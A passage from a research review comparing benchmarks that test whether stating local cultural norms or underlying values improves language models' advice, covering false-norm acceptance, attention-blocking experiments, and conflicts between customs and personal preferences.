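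Adding advice on local dress may well improve the reply for a tourist who hasn't thought about how people dress away from the beach. But a woman who has lived in the country all her life already knows, and may not appreciate being told how to dress when she asked about sunscreen. In a reply of only a few sentences, the advice may also crowd out something she needed, such as how often to reapply the sunscreen.

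SafeWorld's scores can't distinguish these cases, because the judge is given the answer and the reference norm but not the request. An answer that ignored the request and recited the norm would get full marks. The CultureBank judge is given the request, but it also checks only for matching customs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not assess "user benefit", and they recommend letting users reject norm-based advice.

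TaarofBench partly avoids this problem because it rewards models for acting on the norm instead of mentioning it. In taarof, the two can conflict. "Spell it out as an explicit rule, and it stops being taarof," Ali Emami, one of the benchmark's creators, told IBM. For example, a passenger who tells the driver that custom obliges her to refuse the offer describes the norm correctly but spoils the exchange.

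Writing a norm down can also lose detail. In one of the three examples given to NormCraft's untrained writer, the norm is that a guest at a dinner in Iran should decline more food once and then accept. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe a guest who refuses twice and accepts only the third offer. Each rule may be right for some families, but a model given only one could stop one round too early or too late.

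Following a norm can also leave someone worse off. In one TaarofBench scenario, a boss suggests that the team go out for sushi, and the model plays an employee who is allergic to seafood. A fine-tuned Llama welcomed the idea and offered to choose a restaurant that served sushi without seafood. Gohari Sadr and colleagues count this as a failure because an Iranian employee should at first keep dietary needs to herself. That may describe the custom accurately, but an employee who asked an assistant to write her reply would want it to mention the allergy tactfully, even though a reply that hid the allergy would score higher.

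### What users say

Asking people whether an answer helped them would provide better evidence. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) scores helpfulness in a cultural context, but uses another model as the judge. It reports that culturally fine-tuned models improved a combined score for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty by 4 to 6 percent. Such a score may require little local knowledge. The paper's example of a good answer, to a question about whether to serve alcohol at all family gatherings, says that practices vary and that one should consider people's preferences, but names no specific custom.

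*GRAVITY* (2025) surveyed 30 users each from the United States, Brazil, Japan and India, who reported that personalized texts fitted their cultural norms, experiences and values better. But the system also drew on their age, gender, favourite kinds of books and opinions on ten statements about subjects such as ethics and religion, so norms may have contributed little to the result.

A chatbot for older people in Thailand raises the same difficulty. It gained users' trust by using traditional idioms and Buddhist principles, according to *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026), a review that also covers projects outside Africa. The idioms are local ways of speaking, but the principles are closer to values, and the chatbot introduced both together.

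Adding the norms to a prompt that already described the recipient had no clear benefit for Japanese readers of emails translated by GPT-4.5. The Indian writing study compared texts with one another and did not measure how well the suggestions served the writers.

*Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes workshops where participants asked ChatGPT about menstrual health. One participant who wanted help with period pain got suggestions such as lying under a tree. She couldn't use this advice because women there have no private outdoor space and lying down outside would conflict with norms of modesty. Supplying the local norm would have improved the answer even if the answer never mentioned it, since the model could have suggested something to do indoors. A count of matching norms would not capture this improvement.

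The norm would have covered only part of the problem, however, because the advice also depends on a woman's home. If she had a private garden, modesty might not rule out the advice. The workshops also revealed a danger in following local beliefs too closely. ChatGPT's answers about "filthy blood", a misconception about menstruation, were inconsistent, and the researchers worried that it had presented the idea as a possible health concern. Such an answer may sound familiar to the person asking but gives her bad medical information.

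## Does a stated norm help more than the value behind it?

Models' responses improved with worked examples of taarof and with NormCraft's written norms, but neither experiment tested whether the value behind the norm would have worked as well. An Iranian guest who declines food at first is being modest and considerate, and a model told that Iranians prize modesty might infer the custom of refusing at first. Two benchmarks compare the two approaches directly by giving a model the same situation with either the norm or the value.

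### One story, three kinds of help

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, introduced the design. They took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with people from each community, and had GPT-4 turn them into about 2,600 short stories that name no country. These are the stories that exposed Sarvam-M's mistake about passing the salt. In another, Michael cleans his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model again judges whether this is acceptable, unacceptable or neither, and the three kinds of help are:

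- the country, which is Egypt
- the country and a value, appreciation for the host's effort
- the rule that guests should leave a little food to signify abundance and show appreciation

According to the rule, Michael made a mistake. The value could easily mislead a model, since he finished his food to show appreciation.

When given the country and value, the three best models scored 59 to 63 percent, while people scored 91.6 percent. With the rule, GPT-4 reached 87.6 percent and people scored 95.6 percent. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had written the stories. The human score for the country and value rests on only 36 stories, which students from India, China and South Korea judged for their own countries. The paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures for the best models of the time, below 60 percent with the country and value and below 82 percent with the rule.

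### Stories the norm doesn't fit

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) finds that much of the gap between the rule and the value comes from stories whose correct answer is "neither". These stories make up 30 percent of the benchmark, and each is paired with an unrelated rule. In one, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, but the rule is about dressing neatly and avoiding old clothes.

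A model given this rule can identify that the rule doesn't apply. If the prompt names only a country, the model can't identify which norm the question is about and will reasonably answer that thanking a host is acceptable. Stating the value provides at most a hint about which norm is meant.

Singh and colleagues gave the stories to seven newer models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two strongest, with the stories divided by whether the norm applies:

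| Help | Gemini 3.8 Flash: norm applies | Gemini: norm doesn't apply | GPT-5.6 Luna: norm applies | GPT-5.6: norm doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 96.6 | 84.1 | 97.3 | 71.8 |
| Country and value | 96.5 | 14.7 | 85.6 | 10.2 |
| Country | 93.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 1.0 |

Over all the stories, Gemini scored 21 points higher with the rule than with the country and value, and GPT-5.6 scored 27 points higher. On stories where the norm applied, Gemini did as well with the value as with the rule, and almost as well with the country alone, so it must have learned most of the customs in training. GPT-5.6 still did 12 points better with the rule than with the value, and the average gap for all seven models was 10 points. NormAd is therefore evidence that the norm helps more than the value, but much weaker evidence than its overall scores suggest.

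The same stories may account for many of the errors that Sarvam-M and Mistral made about India even when they were given the rule. With the rule stated, the seven models correctly judged 92 percent of the stories where it applied and 47 percent of those where it didn't, partly because the prompt doesn't define "neither". Adding a definition raised the 47 percent figure by 33 points, but it also led models to answer "neither" when the rule did apply, which lowered the 92 percent figure by 13 points.

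### CultureLens

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, built a larger benchmark called CultureLens, in which models also write their own advice. It has 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries, which DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote from the Cultural Atlas. In one, a colleague has just presented a project plan that contains several errors, and the model has to say how to give feedback. The prompt can include some of these statements:

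- **Country:** The interaction takes place in Thailand.
- **Value:** Avoiding harm or offence to others is important.
- **Norm:** People generally avoid criticising others directly.
- **False norm:** People generally criticise others directly.

The researchers tested eight combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Two other language models judged whether each answer agreed with the real norm, without seeing which statements the prompt had included. Human raters agreed with each judge on about 86 percent of a sample.

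Only 3,495 of the scenarios have a value, because many customs, such as which way up to hold a fork, don't express one. The table shows the percentage of open-ended answers that agreed with the norm:

| Help in the prompt | Scenarios | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,261 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 9,261 | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Norm | 9,261 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and norm | 9,261 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
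| Country and false norm | 9,261 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |
| Country | 3,495 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 77.4 |
| Value | 3,495 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| Country and value | 3,495 | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Country, value and norm | 3,495 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 98.1 |

On the smaller set, the value alone was about as useful as the country alone for Llama and Qwen, and less useful for Gemma. Providing both raised scores by 8 to 13 points over the country alone.

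Models scored 7 to 17 points higher with only the norm than with only the value, and the gap was about the same when the prompt also named the country. This comparison is rough because Arif and colleagues don't give separate norm scores for the smaller set of scenarios that have values. Those scenarios seem to be slightly easier, since scores with only the country were 3 to 6 points higher on them, so a matched comparison would probably favour the norm at least as much.

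Giving the models the value as well as the country and norm made little difference. Scores changed by +0.6 points for Llama, −1.3 for Gemma and +2.6 for Qwen, again across different sets of scenarios. This fits the prediction that a value adds little once a model has the norm. But the models already scored 93 to 96 percent with the country and norm, which left little room for improvement.

### What a value leaves open

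Stating the value worked much better when the models only had to choose between two answers than when they gave open-ended advice. Gemma scored 94.1 percent with the value and 97.8 percent with the norm, and Qwen scored 93.4 and 95.3. Both answers already describe an action, so the model only has to use the value to choose one, whereas in open-ended advice it has to come up with the action itself.

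A value can still help a model use the relevant part of its knowledge. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks. These are reasonable ideas, but the documented norm is that free time revolves around family. When the prompt included the value, Gemma put visiting family first. Llama recommended that a company choose its representative in Sudan for language skills and industry expertise. When told that authority and status matter, it recommended a senior, respected figure instead.

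Some values helped more than others. The value of not upsetting other people added only 2 to 6 points to the country's score, probably because models recommend politeness anyway. Values further from the models' usual advice, such as tradition or authority over others, added 11 to 23 points.

### Why naming the country makes a norm credible

The norm practically gives the answer, yet models given only the norm still failed on about a fifth of the scenarios, often because they treated the norm as false. When Gemma was told that most people point at things with their chin, it responded that the scenario was a trick question and that people typically use a finger. It answered correctly when the prompt also mentioned Samoa. Qwen described a Saudi gesture for beckoning someone as incorrect or even rude, but endorsed it when the prompt named the country.

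For countries outside the English-speaking world, models followed 94 to 97 percent of norms that matched what they would have said anyway, but only 61 to 67 percent of those that didn't. Naming the country raised the second figure to between 88 and 92 percent. If a user describes a local custom without naming the country, a model may therefore not follow it about a third of the time.

The models' defaults are closest to American norms. To measure this, Arif and colleagues compared a model's hidden state just before it answered, with and without the country:

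σ = ‖h(country) − h(no country)‖ / ‖h(no country)‖.

A small σ means that naming the country changes little. Of the 75 countries, the United States had the smallest average σ in all three models. Naming the country also increased correct answers more for countries with a larger σ, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

### False norms

Naming a country also makes the models more likely to accept a false norm. Llama could correctly identify declining a second helping as polite in Sweden, but when the prompt claimed the opposite, it said that Swedes consider this impolite. Given the country and a false norm, all three models did worse than with no help. When they had to choose between two answers, they scored 29 to 44 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

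A model that checked the norm against its knowledge of the country should have done better when the prompt named the country. Llama and Gemma instead did 11 and 9 points worse, and Qwen did about the same. The way the prompt presented the false norm mattered much more. The table shows how often the models still gave the right answer:

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama (%) | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) |
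|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Plain statement | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Before the country instead of after it | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
| "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen seems fairly resistant to the claim when it has no source, but accepts it almost every time when it comes from a guide. This is a problem for assistants that look up customs online, because an outdated travel guide would carry more authority than a doubtful user. NormCraft warns its answering model that the norms may be wrong, and these results suggest that such warnings help. By contrast, *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), which also uses NormAd's stories, tells the model that the rule is "always accurate", which encourages it to accept whatever it reads.

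When the prompt named the country and gave a true norm that contradicted the model's own answer, Llama and Gemma switched to the norm about 85 percent of the time. They switched to a false norm 74 and 77 percent of the time. Most of their success with true norms therefore comes from following the prompt, which takes little understanding of the culture. Qwen distinguished true norms from false ones better, switching to true norms 85 percent of the time and to false ones 49 percent of the time.

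### Blocking the norm inside the model

A model that gives a wrong answer after reading a false norm may have lost track of the real custom, or it may still have the right answer available and override it. Arif and colleagues tested which by stopping the model from using the norm while it wrote its answer.

A language model uses attention weights to carry information from one part of a text to another. If α_{t→s}^{(ℓ)} is the weight that position t gives to position s in layer ℓ, the researchers set

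α_{t→s}^{(ℓ)} = 0

for every s in the norm and every t after the user's message. The false norm stayed in the prompt, but the answer could no longer draw on it directly.

Blocking the norm in every layer raised the share of right answers from 18.0 to 58.0 percent for Llama and from 14.2 to 66.5 percent for Gemma. Both models then did about as well as when the prompt mentioned no norm. The improvement came almost entirely from customs they already knew. Blocking raised Llama's score from 25.5 to 88.9 percent on scenarios it could answer from the country alone, but only from 7.3 to 13.9 percent on the others.

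The models therefore still had the knowledge but failed to apply it, as in CAPRI. Here, though, a sentence in the prompt interfered.

Blocking the norm in just a few layers produced most of the full effect. Layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 layers accounted for 73 percent of it, and six of Gemma's 48 layers accounted for 86 percent. Most of Qwen's layers don't have attention weights that the researchers could block, so they replaced the hidden states at the norm's position with an average from the rest of the scenario. Doing this early in the network raised Qwen's score from 47.0 to 76.5 percent. In all three models, true and false norms took effect at the same depth, which suggests that the models process both in much the same way.

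### Training a model to reject false norms

Teaching a model more about a country made the problem worse. Arif and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on scenarios that gave only the country, with good answers based on the real norm. They then trained another version that also saw values, true norms and false norms, and learned to correct the false ones. The results for Llama were as follows:

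| Training | Country only (%) | Country and true norm (%) | Country and false norm (%) | Follows a genuine request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 | 74.9 |
| Country-only examples | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 | 71.9 |
| Plus values and true and false norms | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 25.6 |
| Plus genuine requests | 70.6 | 90.7 | 82.7 | 100.0 |

The second version resisted false norms equally well for eight countries absent from its training, so it had learned a general way of handling doubtful claims. Gemma and Qwen improved similarly, to 88 and 92 percent. All three models became slightly less likely to accept true norms.

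The last column shows a more serious side effect of training against false norms, which taught the models to treat departures from custom as errors. In these prompts, someone in the scenario asks for an exception to the custom, as when a Japanese host asks a guest to keep their shoes on. The guest should do as the host asks, but after the training, Llama gave that advice only a quarter of the time, Gemma 36 percent of the time, and Qwen 21 percent.

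Adding examples of genuine requests fixed this for Llama, the only model the researchers tried it on. However, the test requests were all sincere and closely resembled the training ones. The fixed model also became worse at rejecting false norms when the prompt didn't name a country, falling from 80.4 to 66.6 percent.

### The norm is also the answer key

CultureLens counts an answer as right if it agrees with the documented norm, so a prompt that states the norm nearly states the answer. In one Indonesian scenario, the norm is that people don't open gifts as soon as they receive them, and the correct answer is that the host should put the gift aside and open it later. The model only has to rephrase the norm as advice. Rao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in NormAd, saying that judging a story with the rule provided is little more than checking whether one text follows from another.

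This circularity makes the comparison with values unfair, because a model given the value has to reach an answer that was derived from the norm. A Hungarian who spends the weekend helping an elderly neighbour may be honouring the same value as one who visits family, but CultureLens would mark that answer wrong. The scoring Zhang and colleagues used for NormCraft has the same weakness.

The values in CultureLens also have some unfair advantage, because DeepSeek chose each one to fit the norm. A real assistant would have to decide which of a community's many values matters. Sometimes the value also repeats the norm's wording. Adding the value raised the country's score by 13 to 22 points when the two sentences shared at least two content words, and by 7 to 11 points when they shared none. The value therefore helped even without shared wording, but the average gain is somewhat inflated.

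The small effect of adding a value to a norm may also mean only that the models already had the value, since the country's name alone may activate local values. Arif and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 between how differently the models represent pairs of countries and how much those countries differ on the World Values Survey. The correlations were still 0.23 to 0.44 after adjustment for geography. The "country and norm" condition therefore doesn't test a norm without values, and the result bears only on the weak reading of the sufficiency claim.

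### When the question doesn't match the norm

A norm is less helpful when it doesn't directly answer the question. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested this with 52 ordinary health questions from real forums and 60 invented users from six cultures. In one condition, they told the model outright which norms, such as letting elders make medical decisions, the user followed and which the user rejected.

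For each user, GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of ways to accommodate these preferences and then marked the answers against it. When GPT-5.2 was also the model answering and had no information about the users, it accommodated 3.5 percent of the norms they followed. Telling it the norms raised this to 22.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 2.1 to 26.7 percent. Telling the models which norms a user rejected made much less difference. GPT-5.2's score on those norms rose from 47.3 to 50.9 percent, and Gemini's from 38.2 to 39.4 percent.

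These low scores may exaggerate the models' failure. A typical checklist had roughly 7 to 16 items, and a sensible answer about a rash wouldn't cover them all, even though the researchers chose questions that GPT-5.2 considered relevant to most of the norms. Two human raters agreed with GPT-5.2's marking on only 62 and 64 percent of a sample. CCBench probably understates how much a norm helps, and CultureLens overstates it.

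CCBench could also have compared norms with values, because it derives one from the other. Each user either holds a value (+1) or rejects it (−1), and their attitude to a norm N is the average over the values behind it:

μ(N) = (1/|V_N|) Σ A(v),

where V_N is the set of those values and A(v) is the user's score on each. A positive average means that the user follows the norm, a negative one that they reject it, and zero that they are neutral. For example, hesitating to ask a doctor questions rests on two Afghan values, respect for authority and politeness. A user who holds only one of them is neutral about the norm. Varadarajan and colleagues gave the models the resulting norms but never the values on their own, so the benchmark can't show which would have helped more.

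### What a fairer test would vary

A fairer test would start by using the same scenarios in every condition. If S is the score, the value's extra contribution is then

S(country, norm, value) − S(country, norm).

The scenarios should be hard enough that models fail fairly often even when given the norm, or adding the value won't improve their answers. Some prompts should contain an irrelevant norm or value of the same length, to check whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. Others should contain a false value, which CultureLens did not test.

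The test should also include situations that the stated norm doesn't cover. Suppose we tell a model that Egyptian guests leave some food on the plate to show appreciation, then ask how to respond when the host offers a gift. The rule about food doesn't settle this, but appreciation for the host might. If values help people deal with unfamiliar situations, as Edelman and colleagues argue, stating the value should help more than stating the norm here. A test can't detect this advantage if every question is about the exact norm the model was given.

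Finally, people should judge the answers without seeing the norm. The person asking could say whether the advice helped, and the host could say whether the resulting behaviour was welcome. These judges should come from different regions and generations, because a review of 20 cultural benchmarks (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that such tests tend to treat countries as cultures and overlook differences within them. Using sources other than the Cultural Atlas would also help. NormAd and CultureLens both rely on it, CCBench uses health profiles from Mosaica, one of the organisations behind it, and NormCraft took its training norms from a dataset that builds partly on NormAd. If the Atlas is wrong about how Egyptians treat a clean plate, the same mistake could appear in several of these tests, and a model that agreed with Egyptians would lose marks.

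## What is left undecided once the local norm is known?

In India, dinner guests often wait for the host before they start eating. A guest who knows this may still want to begin while her food is hot, and the host may not mind. A model advising her needs to know the custom and also decide how much weight to give it. Two projects from 2026 study this kind of decision. One sets a stated norm against what people want, and the other asks people which values they would put first in a particular situation.

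### A custom against a preference

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) built a benchmark called PACT from 6,640 scenarios. Some come from NormAd's etiquette stories, and the rest from CultureAtlas, a collection of cultural facts drawn from Wikipedia. In each scenario, one person has to act in front of another, whose country determines the custom. GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference that conflicts with the custom, such as wanting a separate portion when the Ethiopian custom is to share a dish.

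The prompt states both the custom and the preference, and the model has to choose between them. The researchers varied who wanted what. For the Indian dinner, the three configurations would be:

1. The guest wants to start eating, and the host would like her to wait.
2. The guest wants to wait, and the host would like her to start.
3. Both would like her to start.

The model always has the norm, so its choice can't be due to ignorance of the custom. PACT doesn't mark either choice as correct, because either may be reasonable.

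### Some models nearly always choose the custom

The six main models disagreed widely. The table shows how often each allowed the preference, averaged over the three configurations:

| Model | Wikipedia-based customs (%) | Etiquette stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2 | 20.7 |
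| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Borah and colleagues class Llama and GPT as preference-allowing, OLMo as mixed, and the other three models as norm-following. DeepSeek and OLMo swap places depending on the source of the scenarios, so the middle of the ranking is unreliable. The exact rates are also unreliable, since a separate analysis gives a different rate for Llama, 74 percent.

Most models were more likely to allow people to drop a custom when both of them wanted to. On the etiquette stories, Llama allowed it in about 35 percent of cases when only the person acting wanted to, 37 percent when only the other person did, and 75 percent when both did. Larger versions of the open models averaged 2, 9 and 26 percent in the same three situations, so they still favored the custom about three-quarters of the time when neither person wanted it.

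That advice would be strange for two people eating alone, but other people sometimes have a stake in the custom. In one scenario, a Chinese couple wants to plan their wedding privately, without involving their families. DeepSeek's answers always went along with this, Llama's and Qwen's did so 44 percent of the time, and Mistral's and OLMo's never did.

The seriousness of the preference made little difference. On average, the models allowed preferences about matters such as health, safety and privacy 23.5 percent of the time, and minor ones about convenience 24.4 percent of the time. The serious preferences may have conflicted with stricter customs, which would hide some of the effect of seriousness. Some individual results are still worrying. At a Korean dinner where the custom is to accept a cigarette and smoke with the group, Mistral never let the guest decline, while Qwen always did and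 Llama nearly always did.

After instruction tuning, Llama allowed preferences much more often and Qwen slightly more often, while Mistral and DeepSeek favoured custom more. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness leads models to favour the user's wishes, and training for respectful behaviour leads them to favour norms. This is a guess, because they had only the developers' brief public descriptions of the training. Telling the models to balance norms and preferences changed the rate by about one percentage point for five of the six models and by eight points for DeepSeek.

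### The country mattered more than age or gender

Borah and colleagues put the effect of country at 7.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. The models allowed more preferences in Western and Latin American countries and fewer in most of Asia and the Middle East. Llama was most permissive about Australia and among the strictest about Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia.

Some of this may be stereotyping, but the benchmark's scenarios also involve different customs for different countries. One American scenario is about how much to tip, and one Afghan scenario is about whether a woman covers her hair outdoors. A sensible adviser would treat these differently wherever they came up.

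Age and gender had small average effects but could still change an answer. In one Iranian scenario, the custom is to offer an item with the right hand or both hands. A model allowed a younger man to use his left hand but expected an older man to follow the custom.

### People disagree most about their own country

The researchers also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US about 63 of the etiquette scenarios. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in that situation would consider appropriate. Some scenarios were set in the participants' own country, and others in nearby or distant ones.

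| Setting | Would follow the custom (%) | Say the custom is appropriate (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0 | 69.3 | 80–81 |
| Nearby country | 74.5 | 77.7 | 89–91 |
| Distant country | 79.3 | 73.9 | 88–89 |

Agreement is the share of people who chose the more popular option. If h is the share who chose the custom, agreement is max(h, 1 − h), so it can't fall below 50 percent. Many of the groups also seem to have been small. Groups of five people answering at random would average 69 percent agreement, so a score of 80 percent is compatible with a lot of disagreement.

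Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more nuance in norms they know well. The survey also told participants which option followed the local custom. Someone in Britain judging a scenario in Nepal had little other information, whereas a Brazilian could disagree with the description of Brazil. In about 31 percent of answers about their own country, people said that most others would find the alternative appropriate. The stated norm may have been outdated, limited to certain regions, or optional. A model that takes a norm from a reference work may therefore be relying on a description that many locals would dispute.

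People's own choices also differed from what they thought others expected. In one Brazilian scenario, a host offers coffee late in the day. About 80 percent of the Brazilians said accepting was appropriate, but only 20 percent would have accepted. South Africans tended the other way overall, choosing the preference for themselves 34 percent of the time but judging it appropriate 41 percent.

### Models don't know which customs people dispute

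GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority's choice more often than the other models, but a model can do this without distinguishing a 55 percent majority from a 95 percent one. To test whether the models made this distinction, Borah and colleagues asked each one to answer as people of different countries, ages and genders. They then checked whether its answers varied most on the scenarios that divided people. The highest correlation between variation in a model's answers and disagreement among people was only 0.24, again from GPT-5.4-mini.

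Personas did not reliably improve the models' predictions of how often people followed the custom. They reduced OLMo's average error from 27.8 to 21.7 percentage points and Qwen's from 18.8 to 14.6, but raised DeepSeek's from 9.2 to 12.8.

The models often followed the stated custom more strictly than people did. In another Brazilian scenario, a friend near the front of a market queue waves the shopper forward, and the stated custom is to put the friendship before the queue. At least 83 percent of people preferred to keep their place, but the models chose this no more than 20 percent of the time.

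Some of the mismatch comes from the test itself. When asked what it would do, OLMo chose the custom 42 percent of the time when the custom was option A and 88 percent when it was option B. The test also has no compromise answers. A guest who doesn't want coffee late in the day could accept a small cup and leave most of it, or ask for water, and either might be better advice than a plain yes or no.

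### General values are a poor guide to particular cases

Re3Culture, the dataset behind *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, makes it less likely that a model could settle these conflicts just by knowing what people in the country value. For the dataset, more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in two standard questionnaires about their general values, then chose realistic dilemmas that they considered important in their culture. For each dilemma, they ranked the values that should decide it and wrote an answer, once from their own point of view and once from what they took to be their community's.

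The researchers then checked whether a person's questionnaire predicted her priorities in the dilemmas. For example, if her questionnaire put self-direction above conformity, the prediction was correct if she ranked them the same way when both were relevant to a dilemma. Such predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

People's priorities also changed with the topic. On law and social justice, conformity got more weight than self-direction on average (0.201 versus 0.153). On personal life choices, self-direction got about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 versus 0.115). Someone could reasonably want strict rules for drivers and complete freedom in choosing a career, but a single ranking of their values would hide this.

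The figure of 53 percent probably understates how informative the questionnaires are. A language model sorted the values people named into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any mistakes would have pushed the result towards chance. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which values conflict. Even so, a country's average answers could reliably predict a person's choices only if they were much more informative than her own answers.

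### The same answer for different reasons

People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Two Singaporeans considered a dilemma about whether neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. They gave almost the same answer, that it should be a personal choice, but one ranked educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second, while the other ranked people's freedom to choose their own lives first.

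The researchers conclude that answers alone don't reveal people's values. The example also supports relying on norms, because a model could give both Singaporeans advice they accept without knowing which values they hold. The difference in their values might matter if the situation changed. If the power grid were about to fail, the person concerned about resources might accept some pressure from neighbours sooner than the other would.

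Another test suggests that even a ranking of values made for a particular dilemma leaves much undecided. A language model judged 95.3 percent of people's answers consistent with the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values, it still judged 84.5 percent consistent. The order carried some information, but most answers fitted either order.

Rankings were most alike among people from the same culture facing dilemmas on the same topic. Knowing what a community puts first in one family dispute may therefore help a model with another family dispute, even if it doesn't help much with a dispute at work.

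### Regional and culture-tuned models

The same project tested whether models could stand in for people from the four countries. It included five regional models, such as Japan's LLM-jp, and 22 versions of Qwen3.5 27B. The researchers had fine-tuned each version for one country, using survey answers, synthetic cultural data or responses that people had rated highly.

Both groups of models came closer to people's general values when told to answer as someone from the country, but they remained further from the full sample than random subsets of the participants were. That comparison is demanding because everyone in each subset is also in the full sample. The models' answers also varied less than people's did, and were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves. The models matched adults under 45 better than older people, much as models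 in an earlier Singaporean study were better at imitating the young.

For general models such as GPT-5.5, role-play improved the match on a questionnaire about cultural values but did not consistently improve it on the dilemmas, which tested priorities in concrete cases. A developer could therefore tune a model until it matched a national survey and still find that it weighs family duty against a career differently from most people in that country.

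People within a country also differ in their values, so a model has no single set of national values to match. On one of the questionnaires, the average difference between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, close to the average difference of 0.354 between countries.

### The argument that norms are not enough

PACT provides the clearest argument that a model needs values as well as norms. Information that Koreans at a dinner expect a guest to smoke with them, and that this guest would rather not, doesn't give a model a basis for choosing. The model also needs the judgement that her health matters more than a moment of awkwardness, which the description of the custom doesn't supply.

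New cases raise a similar problem. Suppose an Ethiopian family shares one large dish and a guest arrives with flu. The custom, as PACT states it, doesn't mention illness. Someone who knows only the rule might tell the guest to eat from the shared dish, while someone who sees that the point of sharing is closeness could suggest that she take a separate plate but still sit with the family.

The argument is strongest for harmful norms. A community may expect a widow to give up her inheritance, and its members may punish her if she refuses. A complete list of local norms would include this expectation, so the reason to reject it has to come from outside the list. Even Zhang and colleagues, whose NormCraft system is built to supply norms, say that accepted practices can perpetuate discrimination, and that the values of personal agency and protection from harm should guide such conflicts.

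### Exceptions can be part of the custom

One reply is that communities also have norms about when to break their norms. Many hosts will excuse a guest who is ill, has a medical reason to refuse food, or comes from abroad and doesn't know the custom. The models in PACT seem to have learned something similar, since they allowed more preferences when the person acting came from another country. On this view, the advice about flu needs only a fuller description of Ethiopian custom.

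The theory of appropriateness, which defines norms by the approval or disapproval they attract, suggests comparing a norm with a preference by how much people would mind if each were ignored. A Brazilian host may be a little disappointed when a guest declines coffee, but an insult to her parents might end the friendship. A model could learn these facts about Brazil without sharing anyone's values.

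Training on examples can also teach a model to make exceptions, as it taught Llama to respect a Japanese host's request that a guest keep their shoes on. But this doesn't clearly show that norms alone are enough, because Arif and colleagues gave more than norms to the separate model that wrote the training answers. They told it to treat the request as a true report of what the person wanted, not as a claim about custom, and gave it any values behind the custom so that it could take account of what was at stake.

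Norms about exceptions can't cover everything, either. No list will include every reason for leaving a dinner early, and two exceptions can conflict. Knowing how much people would mind also isn't enough for the widow. Her relatives' anger is a good reason for her to be careful, but it doesn't make their claim to her inheritance fair.

A second reply relies on the weak reading of the sufficiency claim, which lets the model use background knowledge it already has. A general model knows that smoking is harmful and that flu spreads, so the prompt does not need to include this. The reply is fair, but PACT shows that models given the same norm and preference can reach opposite decisions. Llama and Mistral both learned from a great deal of human writing, yet one nearly always let the guest refuse the cigarette and the other never did. Developers' training choices evidently affect how a model weighs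 custom against preference, even if nobody intended this.

Re3Culture provides a third reply, that a list of values would not settle these cases either. If a person's questionnaire answers barely predict her priorities in a dilemma, telling a model that Koreans value harmony and health won't show which should take priority at this dinner. This weakens the case for giving a model a country's general values, but not for having it judge the situation. Re3Culture also didn't test whether giving a model someone's values would improve its advice to her.

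### Asking the person

When the answer depends on what the user wants, a model can ask. If a Brazilian guest wants help replying to an offer of coffee, asking whether she minds drinking it at night may be more useful than any further information about Brazil.

A model can also avoid the extra question by giving several answers at once. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small Qwen model to list the possible meanings of a question and answer each one. In one example, a passage names several states that ruled Silesia, and a user who has just asked about Bohemia asks "what other state ruled it". The model should reply that the answer is Greater Moravia if she means the state before Bohemia, Poland if she means the one after, and the Holy Roman Empire if she means the fourteenth century.

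The training rewards complete coverage when a question is ambiguous and penalises extra answers when it is clear. If A is the set of correct answers, P is the set of answers the model gives, and S is the total similarity between matched pairs, the two rewards are

R(ambiguous) = S / |A| and R(clear) = S / |P|.

On questions about passages like this one, the trained model's answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the correct answers, compared with 75.1 for a system that asked clarifying questions. The two systems used different base models, which may explain some of the gap. The trained model gave all the correct answers for 61 percent of the ambiguous questions. But on clear questions it added needless alternatives, and on average only 41 percent of its answers were correct.

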